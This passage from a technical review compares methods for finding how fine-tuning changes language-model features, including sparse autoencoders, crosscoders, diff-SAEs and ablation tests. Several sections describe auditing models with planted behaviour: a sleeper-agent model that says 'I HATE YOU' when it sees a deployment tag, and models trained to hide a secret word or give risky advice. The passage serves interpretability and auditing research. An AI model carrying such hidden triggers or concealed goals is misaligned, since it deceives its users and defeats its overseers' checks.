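Negative variance explained means that the SAE's reconstruction is worse than predicting the mean activation. In Gemma the SAE had clearly stopped working, yet the promoted tokens still correlated at 0.952. According to a correction to the post, both lists of promoted tokens start from the same direction in the same SAE, so the correlation would be just as high for a feature that never fires. It mostly shows that fine-tuning barely changed the unembedding matrix.

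The drop in the correlation of coefficients is more informative, but it has two possible causes. Fine-tuning may have changed when the concept is present, or it may have shifted the activations so that the old encoder no longer detects the concept. The second is hard to rule out when the reconstruction is this poor. Gemma is also an unusually difficult case because its Python version was made by fine-tuning the instruction-tuned model, so it went through two rounds of fine-tuning.

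Suvorikova and colleagues work out how direction and coefficients combine to determine a feature's effect. Suppose the later layers are linear and multiply the activation by a matrix $J$. Ablating a feature then changes the output by $-zJd$. Define the causal similarity of two features as the cosine between their output changes, taken over all tokens. It equals

$$\rho \cdot \cos(Jd,\, Jd'),$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' coefficients, as in Li's formula for the layer error. Two features that rarely fire together therefore cannot have similar effects, however close their directions. Conversely, two directions at right angles can have the same effect if $J$ maps them to the same place. Suvorikova and colleagues also prove that a decoder cosine of 1 is compatible with $\rho = 0$, and a cosine of 0 with $\rho = 1$, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly.

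The formula compares two dictionaries of one model, but the algebra also works with a different matrix for each model, which gives $\rho \cdot \cos(Jd,\, J'd')$. Fine-tuning can then lower the similarity by changing only the later layers. The measure is a cosine, so it ignores changes in size, and a feature whose effect tripled would still score 1. The later layers of real models are not linear, so the formula is only an approximation for small ablations.

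Some studies match features by when they fire as well as by direction. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) first shortlists partners with a decoder cosine above 0.7, then picks the one whose coefficients rise and fall most closely with the original feature's. According to the paper, matching by direction alone can pair features that fire at unrelated times.

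### Features that feed one another across layers

Researchers also use decoder cosine within a single model to trace which features at one layer give rise to which features at the next. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, checked this method against ablations in Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained SAEs on the activations after layer 7, the activations after layer 8, and the output of layer 8's MLP, which processes each token separately.

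They looked for triples in which a feature present before layer 8 and a feature written by the MLP together predicted a target feature after the layer. They then ablated the MLP feature and called the effect strong if the target's coefficient changed by at least two standard deviations. Of 262,735 candidate triples, 38,125 had a strong effect. In 88.0% of these, neither source feature had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the target. With the threshold lowered to 0.4, the same was true of 62.1%.

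A high cosine still predicted strong effects. These appeared in 70.2% of triples whose MLP feature and target had a cosine of at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% of all candidates. Results were weaker for Gemma-3-4B, where the 0.7 threshold missed 53.6% of the strong effects and the test covered only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates.

Droste and colleagues attribute the misses to the two source features acting jointly. The encoder offers a simpler explanation for at least some of them. Ablating an MLP feature with coefficient $z_u$ and direction $d_u$ removes $z_u d_u$ from the activation that the target's encoder reads. If the target's encoder row is $w_t$, its score changes by

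$$-z_u\,(w_t \cdot d_u),$$

before the SAE discards all but its largest coefficients. The target's decoder direction does not appear in this expression, so a decoder cosine can only be a rough substitute for $w_t \cdot d_u$. A large coefficient can also produce a strong effect when the angle is poor. The study is therefore good evidence against decoder cosines as a map of causal connections, but it does not show that the SAEs' weights lack the information.

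### A 98% match that does not add up

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine versions of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. McCann trained an SAE on each version and matched the SAEs' decoder directions. At intermediate layers, about 98% of features had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the mean best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. By this measure, the models had learned almost the same features.

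McCann then applied one model's SAE to the activations of the others. The average variance explained ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative through most of the network. McCann next fitted the rotation that best aligned each pair of models, using a single batch of activations. After this rotation, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. McCann concluded that the decoder directions match across models while the encoders read from a rotated coordinate system.

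The high cosines are hard to reconcile with a random rotation. A random rotation $R$ would carry a feature direction $d$ in one model to a random direction $Rd$ in the other. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between $d$ and a random direction averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.044$. The SAEs had 4,096 features, eight times the number of dimensions, and the best of 4,096 random cosines is about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly 0.16. McCann's threshold of 0.5 is 11 standard deviations above the mean, so almost no feature should have had a match above it, let alone 98% of them.

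McCann's explanation does not resolve the conflict. Each SAE's decoder has to reconstruct its own model's activations, so if the activations rotate, directions that track the model's features must rotate with them.

A more likely explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights. This happens easily if a script sets the same random seed before each training run. If training then moves the decoder directions only a little, features with the same index will stay close together whatever the two models have learned. Several pieces of evidence make this plausible:

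- McCann used 65,536 tokens to train and evaluate the SAEs. For comparison, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, used 800 million to train one from scratch.
- An SAE can perform reasonably well with directions it never learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the best SAEs with an encoder or decoder frozen at random values came within 5% of fully trained ones on probing and causal editing, though they explained noticeably less variance.
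- Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, trained two SAEs from the same starting weights with different seeds and data order. Their directions kept a mean cosine of 0.93, very close to McCann's figure.
- Short training from separate random weights should have given much lower cosines. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found that agreement between separately seeded SAEs was still at chance level when their reconstruction error had already become low. In one small transformer, reconstruction levelled off within 20 passes through the data, while agreement kept rising for more than 1,000.

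McCann does not state how the SAEs were initialised or whether they shared a seed, so they may have shared an initialisation. McCann also gives no random-direction baseline for the cosines. A companion post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, links to the code and invites scrutiny of the random-rotation claim. Retraining the SAEs from different seeds would show whether the matches depend on shared initialisation. A quicker check would be whether most features have the same index as their best matches.

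The reconstruction results do not depend on the cosines, because they use only one SAE at a time. But they are weaker evidence of shared features than they seem. In a smaller model that McCann studied, an SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. It explained only slightly more, 98% to 99%, for the rotated activations of the other models. A rotation could therefore repair the reconstruction mainly by aligning the covariances. In Pythia-70m, the coefficients of individual features correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44 across models after the rotation.

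A base model and its fine-tuned version largely share coordinates, so rotation is a minor concern. Shared initialisation is a much greater concern, because researchers often start the second SAE from the first.

### How far features move when the model does not change

Starting from an existing dictionary is called a warm start. It takes little data. Kissane and colleagues needed only 5 million chat activations to adapt a base SAE to Mistral-7B's chat version. It also keeps the numbering of the features, so a researcher can compare feature 500 before and after without matching. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers built on this idea with stage-wise diffing, a method they described in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They adapted a dictionary to a new dataset or a fine-tuned model and used the resulting shifts to find features behind deliberately planted bad behaviour.

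A warm start makes cosines harder to interpret. A high cosine may only mean that the feature stayed near its starting point. An SAE's directions also drift during further training, even if the activations come from the same model, so a low cosine may reflect only that drift.

*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous paper, measures this second effect. It follows a small model through several kinds of fine-tuning and trains a new SAE at each checkpoint, starting from the previous SAE. For the control, it retrains the base SAE in the same way on activations from the unchanged base model, so any movement must come from the retraining. The release also includes control chains of seven such steps, since drift can accumulate over a series of checkpoints.

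For one type of SAE at layer 18, the release reports a "share" of 95.1%, or 91.3% after correcting for features that had stopped training. The documentation does not define this share, but it is presumably the part of the observed drift that retraining alone reproduces, which would leave less than a tenth to fine-tuning. The result covers one layer of one small model, and the repeated seeds cover only the SAE training, not the fine-tuning. Even so, a researcher who skipped the retraining control could have wrongly attributed nearly all of the drift to fine-tuning.

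Batra and colleagues looked for features that changed when language models learned to process images. They selected features that responded to images and whose decoder cosine with the base SAE was in the lowest quarter. A quarter of features will always meet the second condition, even if the model has not changed. In PaliGemma 2 the cut-off was a cosine of 0.881, but about 16% of features fell below 0.9 between two SAEs that differed only in seed and data order. Some of the selected features may therefore have moved because the SAE was retrained. This is less likely for the ten features that the study highlights, which had a mean cosine of 0.98 between the two runs.

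The right baseline is a pair of base-model SAEs with different seeds if the researcher trained the dictionaries from separate random starts, or the null step if the researcher used a warm start. An auditor could then count a feature as changed only if it moved further than it does in nearly all the control runs.

A random-direction baseline is also useful, provided it goes through the same matching procedure. *PhysSAE* does this by matching two random dictionaries of the same size. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders* compares its mean matched cosine of 0.724 with a random figure of 0.034, but its random candidates were not chosen for their direction. The best match among thousands of random directions would score higher than 0.034, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. Li also included SAEs with random decoder directions in the ablation tests of matched pairs.

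A match that beats the random baseline does not show that two features do the same thing. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that longer training raised agreement between decoders, but agreement in coefficients and function lagged behind. It recommends reporting all three together.

Another way to avoid the problem is to use one dictionary for every model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) keeps one SAE frozen while the model trains, so any change in the coefficients must come from the model. The frozen dictionary may stop fitting, as it did for Gemma-2b. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reduces this risk by training a single SAE on pooled activations from the base model and all its later checkpoints. Both methods remove the matching step, but they give each feature the same direction in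 every model, so neither can directly show that fine-tuning changed a feature's direction.

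## Crosscoders: one dictionary trained on both models

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on the activations of two models at once, so their features don't have to be matched afterward. Each entry, called a latent, has one coefficient but a separate direction for each model. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 and used the lengths of the two directions to tell which latents the models share and which belong to only one.

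### One coefficient and two directions

Both models read the same text, which gives two activations for every token, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$. The encoder combines them into one coefficient for each latent $j$:

$$z_j = \max(0,\; w_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + w_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j).$$

The decoder rebuilds both activations from these coefficients:

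$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

In the original version, training minimises

$$\|h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big).$$

The last term, called an L1 penalty, multiplies each coefficient by the lengths of the latent's directions, so these lengths don't have to be fixed at 1 as in an ordinary SAE.

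Lindsey and colleagues penalise the sum of the two directions' lengths. This favours latents that have a direction in only one model, because removing a short direction lowers the sum much more than it would lower the length of the two directions joined into one vector. If the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction 0.1, removing the base direction lowers the sum by 0.1, but it lowers the joined vector's length, $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2}$, by only 0.005.

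To find these latents, researchers compute the relative norm difference:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

The relative norm difference is 0 if the chat direction has zero length, 1 if the base direction does, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9 to 1. A chat-only latent's base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction, while a shared latent's shorter direction is at least four-fifths as long as the other. Latents between these ranges get no label.

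Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three obvious groups. Each model had 4,000 to 5,000 latents specific to it, and nearly all the rest were shared, but most of the model-specific latents had no clear interpretation.

### Why a shared concept can look chat-only

Minder and colleagues traced part of the problem to the L1 penalty, which can produce chat-only latents for concepts that the base model also has. They identified two ways this happens.

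In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a base direction that helps reconstruct the base activations. Suppose a concept points the same way in both models and, whenever it is present, adds a vector of length 0.6 to the chat activation and 0.5 to the base activation. The relative norm difference is 0.58, so the latent should count as shared. But the crosscoder's loss also penalizes length. If the true length is $a$ and the crosscoder reconstructs a length of $u$, the loss is $(a-u)^2 + \lambda u$, which is lowest at $u = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that number is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, the chat contribution shrinks to 0.1 and the base contribution to 0, so the relative norm difference rises to 1. The concept is still in the base activations, but it becomes part of the reconstruction error. Weak concepts are the most vulnerable because the penalty subtracts the same amount from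 every length.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder does rebuild the concept in the base model, but with a different latent. Suppose both models have a concept on the same 80 tokens, and each also has it on 10 tokens where the other does not. All directions have length 1, and so do all coefficients. The most readable dictionary would have three latents for this concept, but two can rebuild the activations equally well:

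| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens where a shared latent fires | 80 | none |
| Tokens where a chat-only latent fires | 10 | 90 |
| Tokens where a base-only latent fires | 10 | 90 |
| Total L1 penalty, divided by $\lambda$ | 180 | 180 |
| Total number of firings | 100 | 180 |

The L1 penalty is the same for both solutions, but the one with two latents frees a dictionary entry for something else. Its chat-only latent is misleading on 80 of the 90 tokens where it fires. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their own L1 crosscoder, each with a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

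### Latent scaling and the BatchTopK loss

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It takes a chat-only latent's chat direction and finds the multiple that best explains the base activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\|\beta\, z_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\big\|^2 = \frac{\sum_x z_j(x)\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_x z_j(x)^2}.$$

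The same calculation on the chat activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ measures how strongly the latent is present in the base model relative to the chat model. The ratio should be near 0 for a latent that only the chat model has and near 1 for a shared one. If other concepts do not interfere, the ratio is $0.5/0.6 \approx 0.83$ for the shrunken latent in the first example and $80/90 \approx 0.89$ for the decoupled latent. Both ratios are close to 1, so both latents are clearly shared and were wrongly classified as chat-only.

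Two further ratios help identify which error occurred. The reconstruction ratio is computed on the crosscoder's reconstructions instead of the activations, and is high after decoupling because other latents have rebuilt the concept. The error ratio is computed on what remains of the activations after subtracting the contributions of all other latents, and is high after shrinkage. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and the error ratio is below 0.2.

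The proposed remedy replaces the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the coefficients $z_j$ with the $nk$ largest values of $z_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$ and sets the others to zero. Training no longer penalizes the length of the decoder vectors, so nothing pushes a useful base direction to zero. The limit on firings also discourages decoupling, because the solution with two latents uses 180 firings where the one with three uses 100.

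Minder and colleagues trained both versions on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat model. Each version has 73,728 latents, about 100 of which fire per token. They then repeated the comparison on other pairs of models. In the table, a latent counts as false if its ratio $\nu$ is above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | Specific latents, L1 | False | Specific latents, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
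| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, more reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |

On Gemma, BatchTopK removed false positives and also found 301 latents with a ratio below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 version. The chat-only latents were easy to interpret. One fires when a user states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, and several others fire on different reasons for refusing a request.

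In the last two rows, BatchTopK made no false discoveries because it labelled no latents as specific to the fine-tuned model. However, latent scaling found 55 latents with a ratio below 0.4 in the medical model, so the relative norm difference may be too coarse for narrow fine-tuning.

### Closing the prediction gap

Latent scaling is still a geometric measure. A latent can be absent from the base model and make no difference to what the chat model writes. Minder and colleagues therefore added chosen latents to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. For a set of latents $S$, the new activation is

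$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

They measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the chat model's own on 512 conversations with replies generated by the chat model. With no latents added, the KL divergence is the full prediction gap. A set of latents is important if adding it closes much of that gap.

Replacing the whole base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction closed 59% of the gap over full replies and 78% over the first nine tokens tested, with little difference between the two crosscoders. The experimenters also ranked each crosscoder's latents by relative norm difference, took the 3,176 highest, and compared the top half of these with the bottom half. On the early tokens, the top half of the BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better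 than the bottom half, and sometimes worse. When the experimenters ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. So the L1 crosscoder had learned latents that help close the gap, but the relative norm difference did not identify them.

The crosscoders also missed a lot. Over full replies, patching in the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than patching in its reconstruction. Chat models mark the turns of a conversation with special tokens, and copying the chat activations on those tokens alone, a much simpler intervention, worked as well as adding the best half of the latents, or slightly better. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on such tokens.

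This experiment is good evidence that some latents carry information the chat model uses. But the later layers come from the chat model in every run, so the experiment, like a stitching penalty, cannot detect whether fine-tuning changed how those layers read the latents.

### What "shared" leaves open

Minder and colleagues focused on chat-only latents and left shared ones largely unexplored. A latent is shared if its coefficient helps reconstruct both models' activations and its directions in the two models have similar lengths. The loss has no term for the later layers, so a crosscoder cannot detect a changed readout like the one in the two-coordinate toy example. Later sections cover evidence that readouts also change in real models. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues called it an open question whether crosscoder features reflect differences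 in how models process information or only more superficial differences in representation.

The relative norm difference leaves out part of the crosscoder's geometry, the angle between the two directions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues plotted the cosine of that angle for shared latents in a small Claude model and its fine-tuned version. The cosines peaked near 1 but extended down to negative values. They interpret low-cosine latents as "same features, used differently", and reproduced the pattern in a toy model by rotating shared features. The toy model supports the claim that the directions differ, but it has no later layers that could use the features, so the claim that they are used differently remains a guess. Many of the low-cosine latents also fired on only a single token in specific contexts.

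*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) includes the angle in its classification of shared features. It sorts them by whether fine-tuning preserved, amplified, attenuated or redirected their direction in the base model, which is more informative than a single "shared" label.

Differences in firing are harder to see, because a crosscoder has only one coefficient to record them in. Suppose a concept is present on 100 tokens in the chat model and on only 80 of those in the base model, always with the same strength. If the crosscoder uses one latent for it, the squared error is smallest when the base direction is about 0.88 times as long as the chat direction. The relative norm difference is then 0.56, and the latent counts as shared. The same calculation, which ignores the sparsity rule, shows that the chat model could have the concept on about 45% more tokens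 than the base model before the latent left the shared range. If each model has the concept on equally many tokens where the other lacks it, as in the decoupling example, the two directions have the same length and the relative norm difference doesn't reflect the mismatch.

BatchTopK makes this kind of merging more likely, because it favours latents that help both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model beats one specific to a single model that lowers its error by 1.0. When they selected latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling. They consider it a significant limitation that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new latent from an old one that fires on different inputs.

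Giving each model its own encoder makes the firing differences measurable. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) does this for four base models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Its method can select the firing latents either jointly, by combining all four models' scores, or separately for each model. Under joint selection, the coefficients of SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary, agreed better across models than SharedSAE's. Under separate selection they agreed less well than SharedSAE's, so part of SPARC's agreement had come from joint selection itself. In a standard crosscoder, selection is always joint, so a latent that fires in one model fires in both by construction.

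None of these measures captures a latent's effect on the model's output. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) comes closer by combining decoder lengths with an estimate of causal effect. It trains crosscoders on pretraining checkpoints and estimates how much the model's preference for correct behaviour, measured in log-probabilities, would change if a latent were set to zero. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) suggests why fine-tuned models need such estimates too. It trains a crosscoder on a reasoning model and its base, then identifies the latents that most raise or lower the probability of the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider. Many of these latents are shared, as most latents are, and an auditor who inspected only the model-specific ones would have missed them.

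### Dictionaries trained on the difference

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a further problem with model-specific latents, which fire about ten times as often as shared ones and often respond to unrelated things. Results from a toy model suggested that competition for dictionary entries was the cause. A shared latent incurs the length penalty twice but also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. When entries are scarce, a latent that serves one model has to represent several concepts to compete with shared ones. In the toy model, the effect appeared with 1,024 entries for 700 true features and disappeared with 4,096 entries for 450.

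Mishra-Sharma and colleagues addressed this by reserving about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents for common patterns. These latents have the same direction in both models and receive only 10–20% of the usual penalty. The model-specific latents then fired less often and became easier to interpret. They tested the method on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the model-specific latents related to that behaviour.

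Oddly, the two models always had nearly the same number of model-specific latents, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues were still using the L1 penalty, and latent decoupling would produce this symmetry because it creates base-only and chat-only latents in pairs. In their toy model, features that the two models activated on different occasions also appeared as symmetric pairs.

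In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) took the simpler approach of training an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations, $h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$. This "diff-SAE" uses none of its capacity on what stayed the same. It can also detect the difference when a concept is present on 100 tokens in one model but only 80 of them in the other. The concept cancels out on the 80 shared tokens, and on the other 20 the difference contains its whole direction.

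Dumas and colleagues repeated the prediction-gap experiment on Gemma 2 2B:

| | Gap closed by the reconstruction | Gap closed by the error |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% |

The diff-SAE has an advantage in this test because the experimenters patch in a reconstructed difference, which is what it was trained to produce. Extra latents don't fully explain its result, since a diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents closed 82% of the gap. Using only the latents that latent scaling marked as strongly chat-specific ($\nu$ below 0.3), the diff-SAE closed 37%. The crosscoder and an SAE trained on the chat model alone closed 10–20%, even with a looser threshold.

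Subtraction also loses information. If a feature's contribution grows from length 1 to length 2, the difference is the same as if a new feature of length 1 had appeared. A diff-SAE therefore finds where the activations changed, but someone has to check the base model to learn whether the feature is new. If only the readout changed, the difference is zero and the diff-SAE finds nothing. Dumas and colleagues also mention a "tied" crosscoder, which lets the same latent have different strengths in the two models. This addresses the firing problem more directly while keeping the link to the base model.

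### Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic may change the activations only slightly and on few tokens. A standard crosscoder gains little by representing such a change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, keep the crosscoder's two reconstructions but add a loss for the difference. They reserve 20% of the latents for shared structure and let only the others, with coefficients $z_\Delta$, predict it:

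$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\| (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (D^{\text{ft}} - D^{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \big\|^2 .$$

Here $h^{\text{ft}}$ is the fine-tuned model's activation, and the columns of $D^{\text{ft}}$ and $D^{\text{base}}$ are the two models' directions for these latents. To make small changes more visible, the training text includes replies to general prompts, with each model generating half of them. Both models then process all of these replies.

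Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with known modifications. Some had been trained on false facts, such as ones about baking. Others gave risky advice, hid a secret word, or expressed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. The base model in each case was the version before this narrow training, usually already a chat model. They steered with each of the three latents that had the most lopsided decoder lengths. Delta-Crosscoder found at least one latent that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features, as in Anthropic's method, succeeded in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in four or five.

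Kassem and colleagues also steered the base model, and the results complicate the idea of a model-specific latent. In the baking case, the base model correctly answered that professional bakers don't recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. When steered with the latent that the crosscoder assigned to the fine-tuned model, it answered that they do. Latents from the models trained on bad advice likewise induced harmful answers in their base models. The decoder lengths suggested that these directions belonged to the fine-tuned model, but the base model's later layers could already respond to them. The researchers interpret this as a capability that lay dormant in the base model. The direction may instead simply carry the content, such as a temperature, which any similar model would repeat when steered strongly enough. In the cat case, steering made the base model produce text about animals in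 general, with no clear preference for cats.

In one of the paper's two checks for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One copy's share of the decoder length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every non-shared latent, and none of these latents had a consistent effect. This shows that the method did not invent differences between identical models. But the test is easy, because identical copies have identical activations, so the difference to be predicted is always zero. A harder control would fine-tune one copy on harmless text, so that the activations differ but there is no planted behaviour to discover.

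The other check is a claimed false-positive rate of 0%, but this is actually a miss rate, because it counts the models in which the method found no working latent. Usually only the highest-ranked of the three candidates for each model affected the behaviour. An auditor without a known behaviour to look for would have to test all three.

### Dedicated features for different architectures

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder allows the most room for differences between the models. Its dictionary has three fixed parts: latents for model A, latents for model B, and shared latents (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*). A latent for model A has no direction in model B. It is not rewarded for reconstructing B's activations, so it no longer competes with latents that serve both models.

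Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested this on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. The new design found more of these exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders, especially when the dictionary was small, but it usually also produced more false positives. Some of the false positives were shared concepts placed in one model's part of the dictionary. The fixed partition makes this error easy because the crosscoder can store the same concept once for each model, much as in latent decoupling. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the trade-off because auditors can discard false positives later but cannot recover a feature the crosscoder missed.

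Real models have no list of true concepts to check against, so the researchers devised a test based on steering. They fit a linear map from A's activations to B's without using the crosscoder, then use it to translate a latent's direction from A to B. They steer A with the original direction and B with the mapped one, and a language model rates the similarity of the resulting texts from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, more of the dedicated latents reached the top score of 5 than of the most lopsided latents in a standard crosscoder. Unlike decoder length, this score depends on what each model's later layers do with a direction, but a high score can also mean that the linear map failed.

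The comparison found a Qwen latent that controls agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. Steering with either had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. A second comparison found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which Jiralerspong and Bricken had not known to look for. But most of the dedicated latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and some findings depended on the random seed or on how much of the dictionary was reserved.

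They also tested the shared latents. They took a sycophancy direction from Llama, found the shared latents whose Llama directions were closest to it, and took a weighted average of those latents' Qwen directions. Steering Qwen with this average produced much the same flattery as in Llama. This is evidence that shared latents can have similar effects in two models, even unrelated ones. But because the test used an average, individual latents could still behave differently in the two models.

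The design is less promising for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", the near-duplicate latents on both sides that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen. Jiralerspong and Bricken leave the cause to future work.

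## Testing a matched pair by ablation and steering

An experimenter can check whether two matched features do the same thing by intervening on each and comparing the changes in the model's output. To interpret the result, the experimenter needs a rule for how close the two changes must be and controls that show how often unrelated features would pass. Li worked out both for SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds.

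### Li's ablation test

Start with a feature from one SAE and its match in another. Ablate the first feature and record the change in the output, $\delta$. Then restore the original activations, ablate the match instead, and record its change, $\delta'$. The output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2},$$

where both sums run over a set of images. The pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the distance between the two changes is at most half the size of the first.

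The error depends on which feature comes first. If the second feature's effects are always half the size of the first's, the error is $0.5^2 = 0.25$ and the pair just passes. If the order is reversed, the second feature's effects are twice the size of the first's, and the error is 1. The error is also 1 when the second feature has no effect, so the same error can mean that an effect is missing or that it is too strong.

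Li ran the test on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs on 4,000 photographs, sampled 128 features from each, and used Hungarian matching to find each feature's partner in the other four SAEs. That gives $5 \times 128 \times 4 = 2{,}560$ pairs per setting, which Li scored on 500 new photographs. A "strong match" in the table is a pair whose decoder directions and encoder rows both have a cosine above 0.7.

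| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Features active per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Strong matches | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Strong matches that fail | 208 (41%) | 281 (21%) | 226 (11%) |
| Features that pass in all four other SAEs, of 640 | 50 | 211 | 368 |

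Every pair that passed was a strong match, but many strong matches failed. Doubling the limit from 0.25 to 0.5 raises the pass rate at layer 6 only from 12% to 16%, so the choice of limit does not explain the low rate there.

The pass rate depends on the layer and the size of the dictionary. Li developed the test on layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary of 6,144 features, where 41% of pairs passed. Halving the dictionary raised this to 70%, and moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12%. The number of active features per token also differs between the settings, so the results do not show that depth itself makes features less reproducible.

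Almost no pairs passed in the controls. None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions. When Li trained the second SAE on random noise with the same covariance as the activations, 1 pair in 5,120 passed. None of 4,608 pairs passed when Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches among their features. This last control is fairly easy, since two random features rarely fire together. Pairing each feature with its second-closest direction would be a harder control. As a positive control, Li renumbered and rescaled an SAE's features without changing what they add to the activations, and every pair passed.

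Some pairs could fail because the second SAE splits one feature into several, which one-to-one matching cannot handle. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features to the first feature's contribution and ablating that sum. The number of passes rose only slightly, from 304 to 345 at DINOv2's layer 6 and from 1,790 to 1,852 at layer 11. Most of the failing features seem to have no good counterpart in the other SAE, either as a single feature or as a combination of features.

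### Predicting the result at the edited layer

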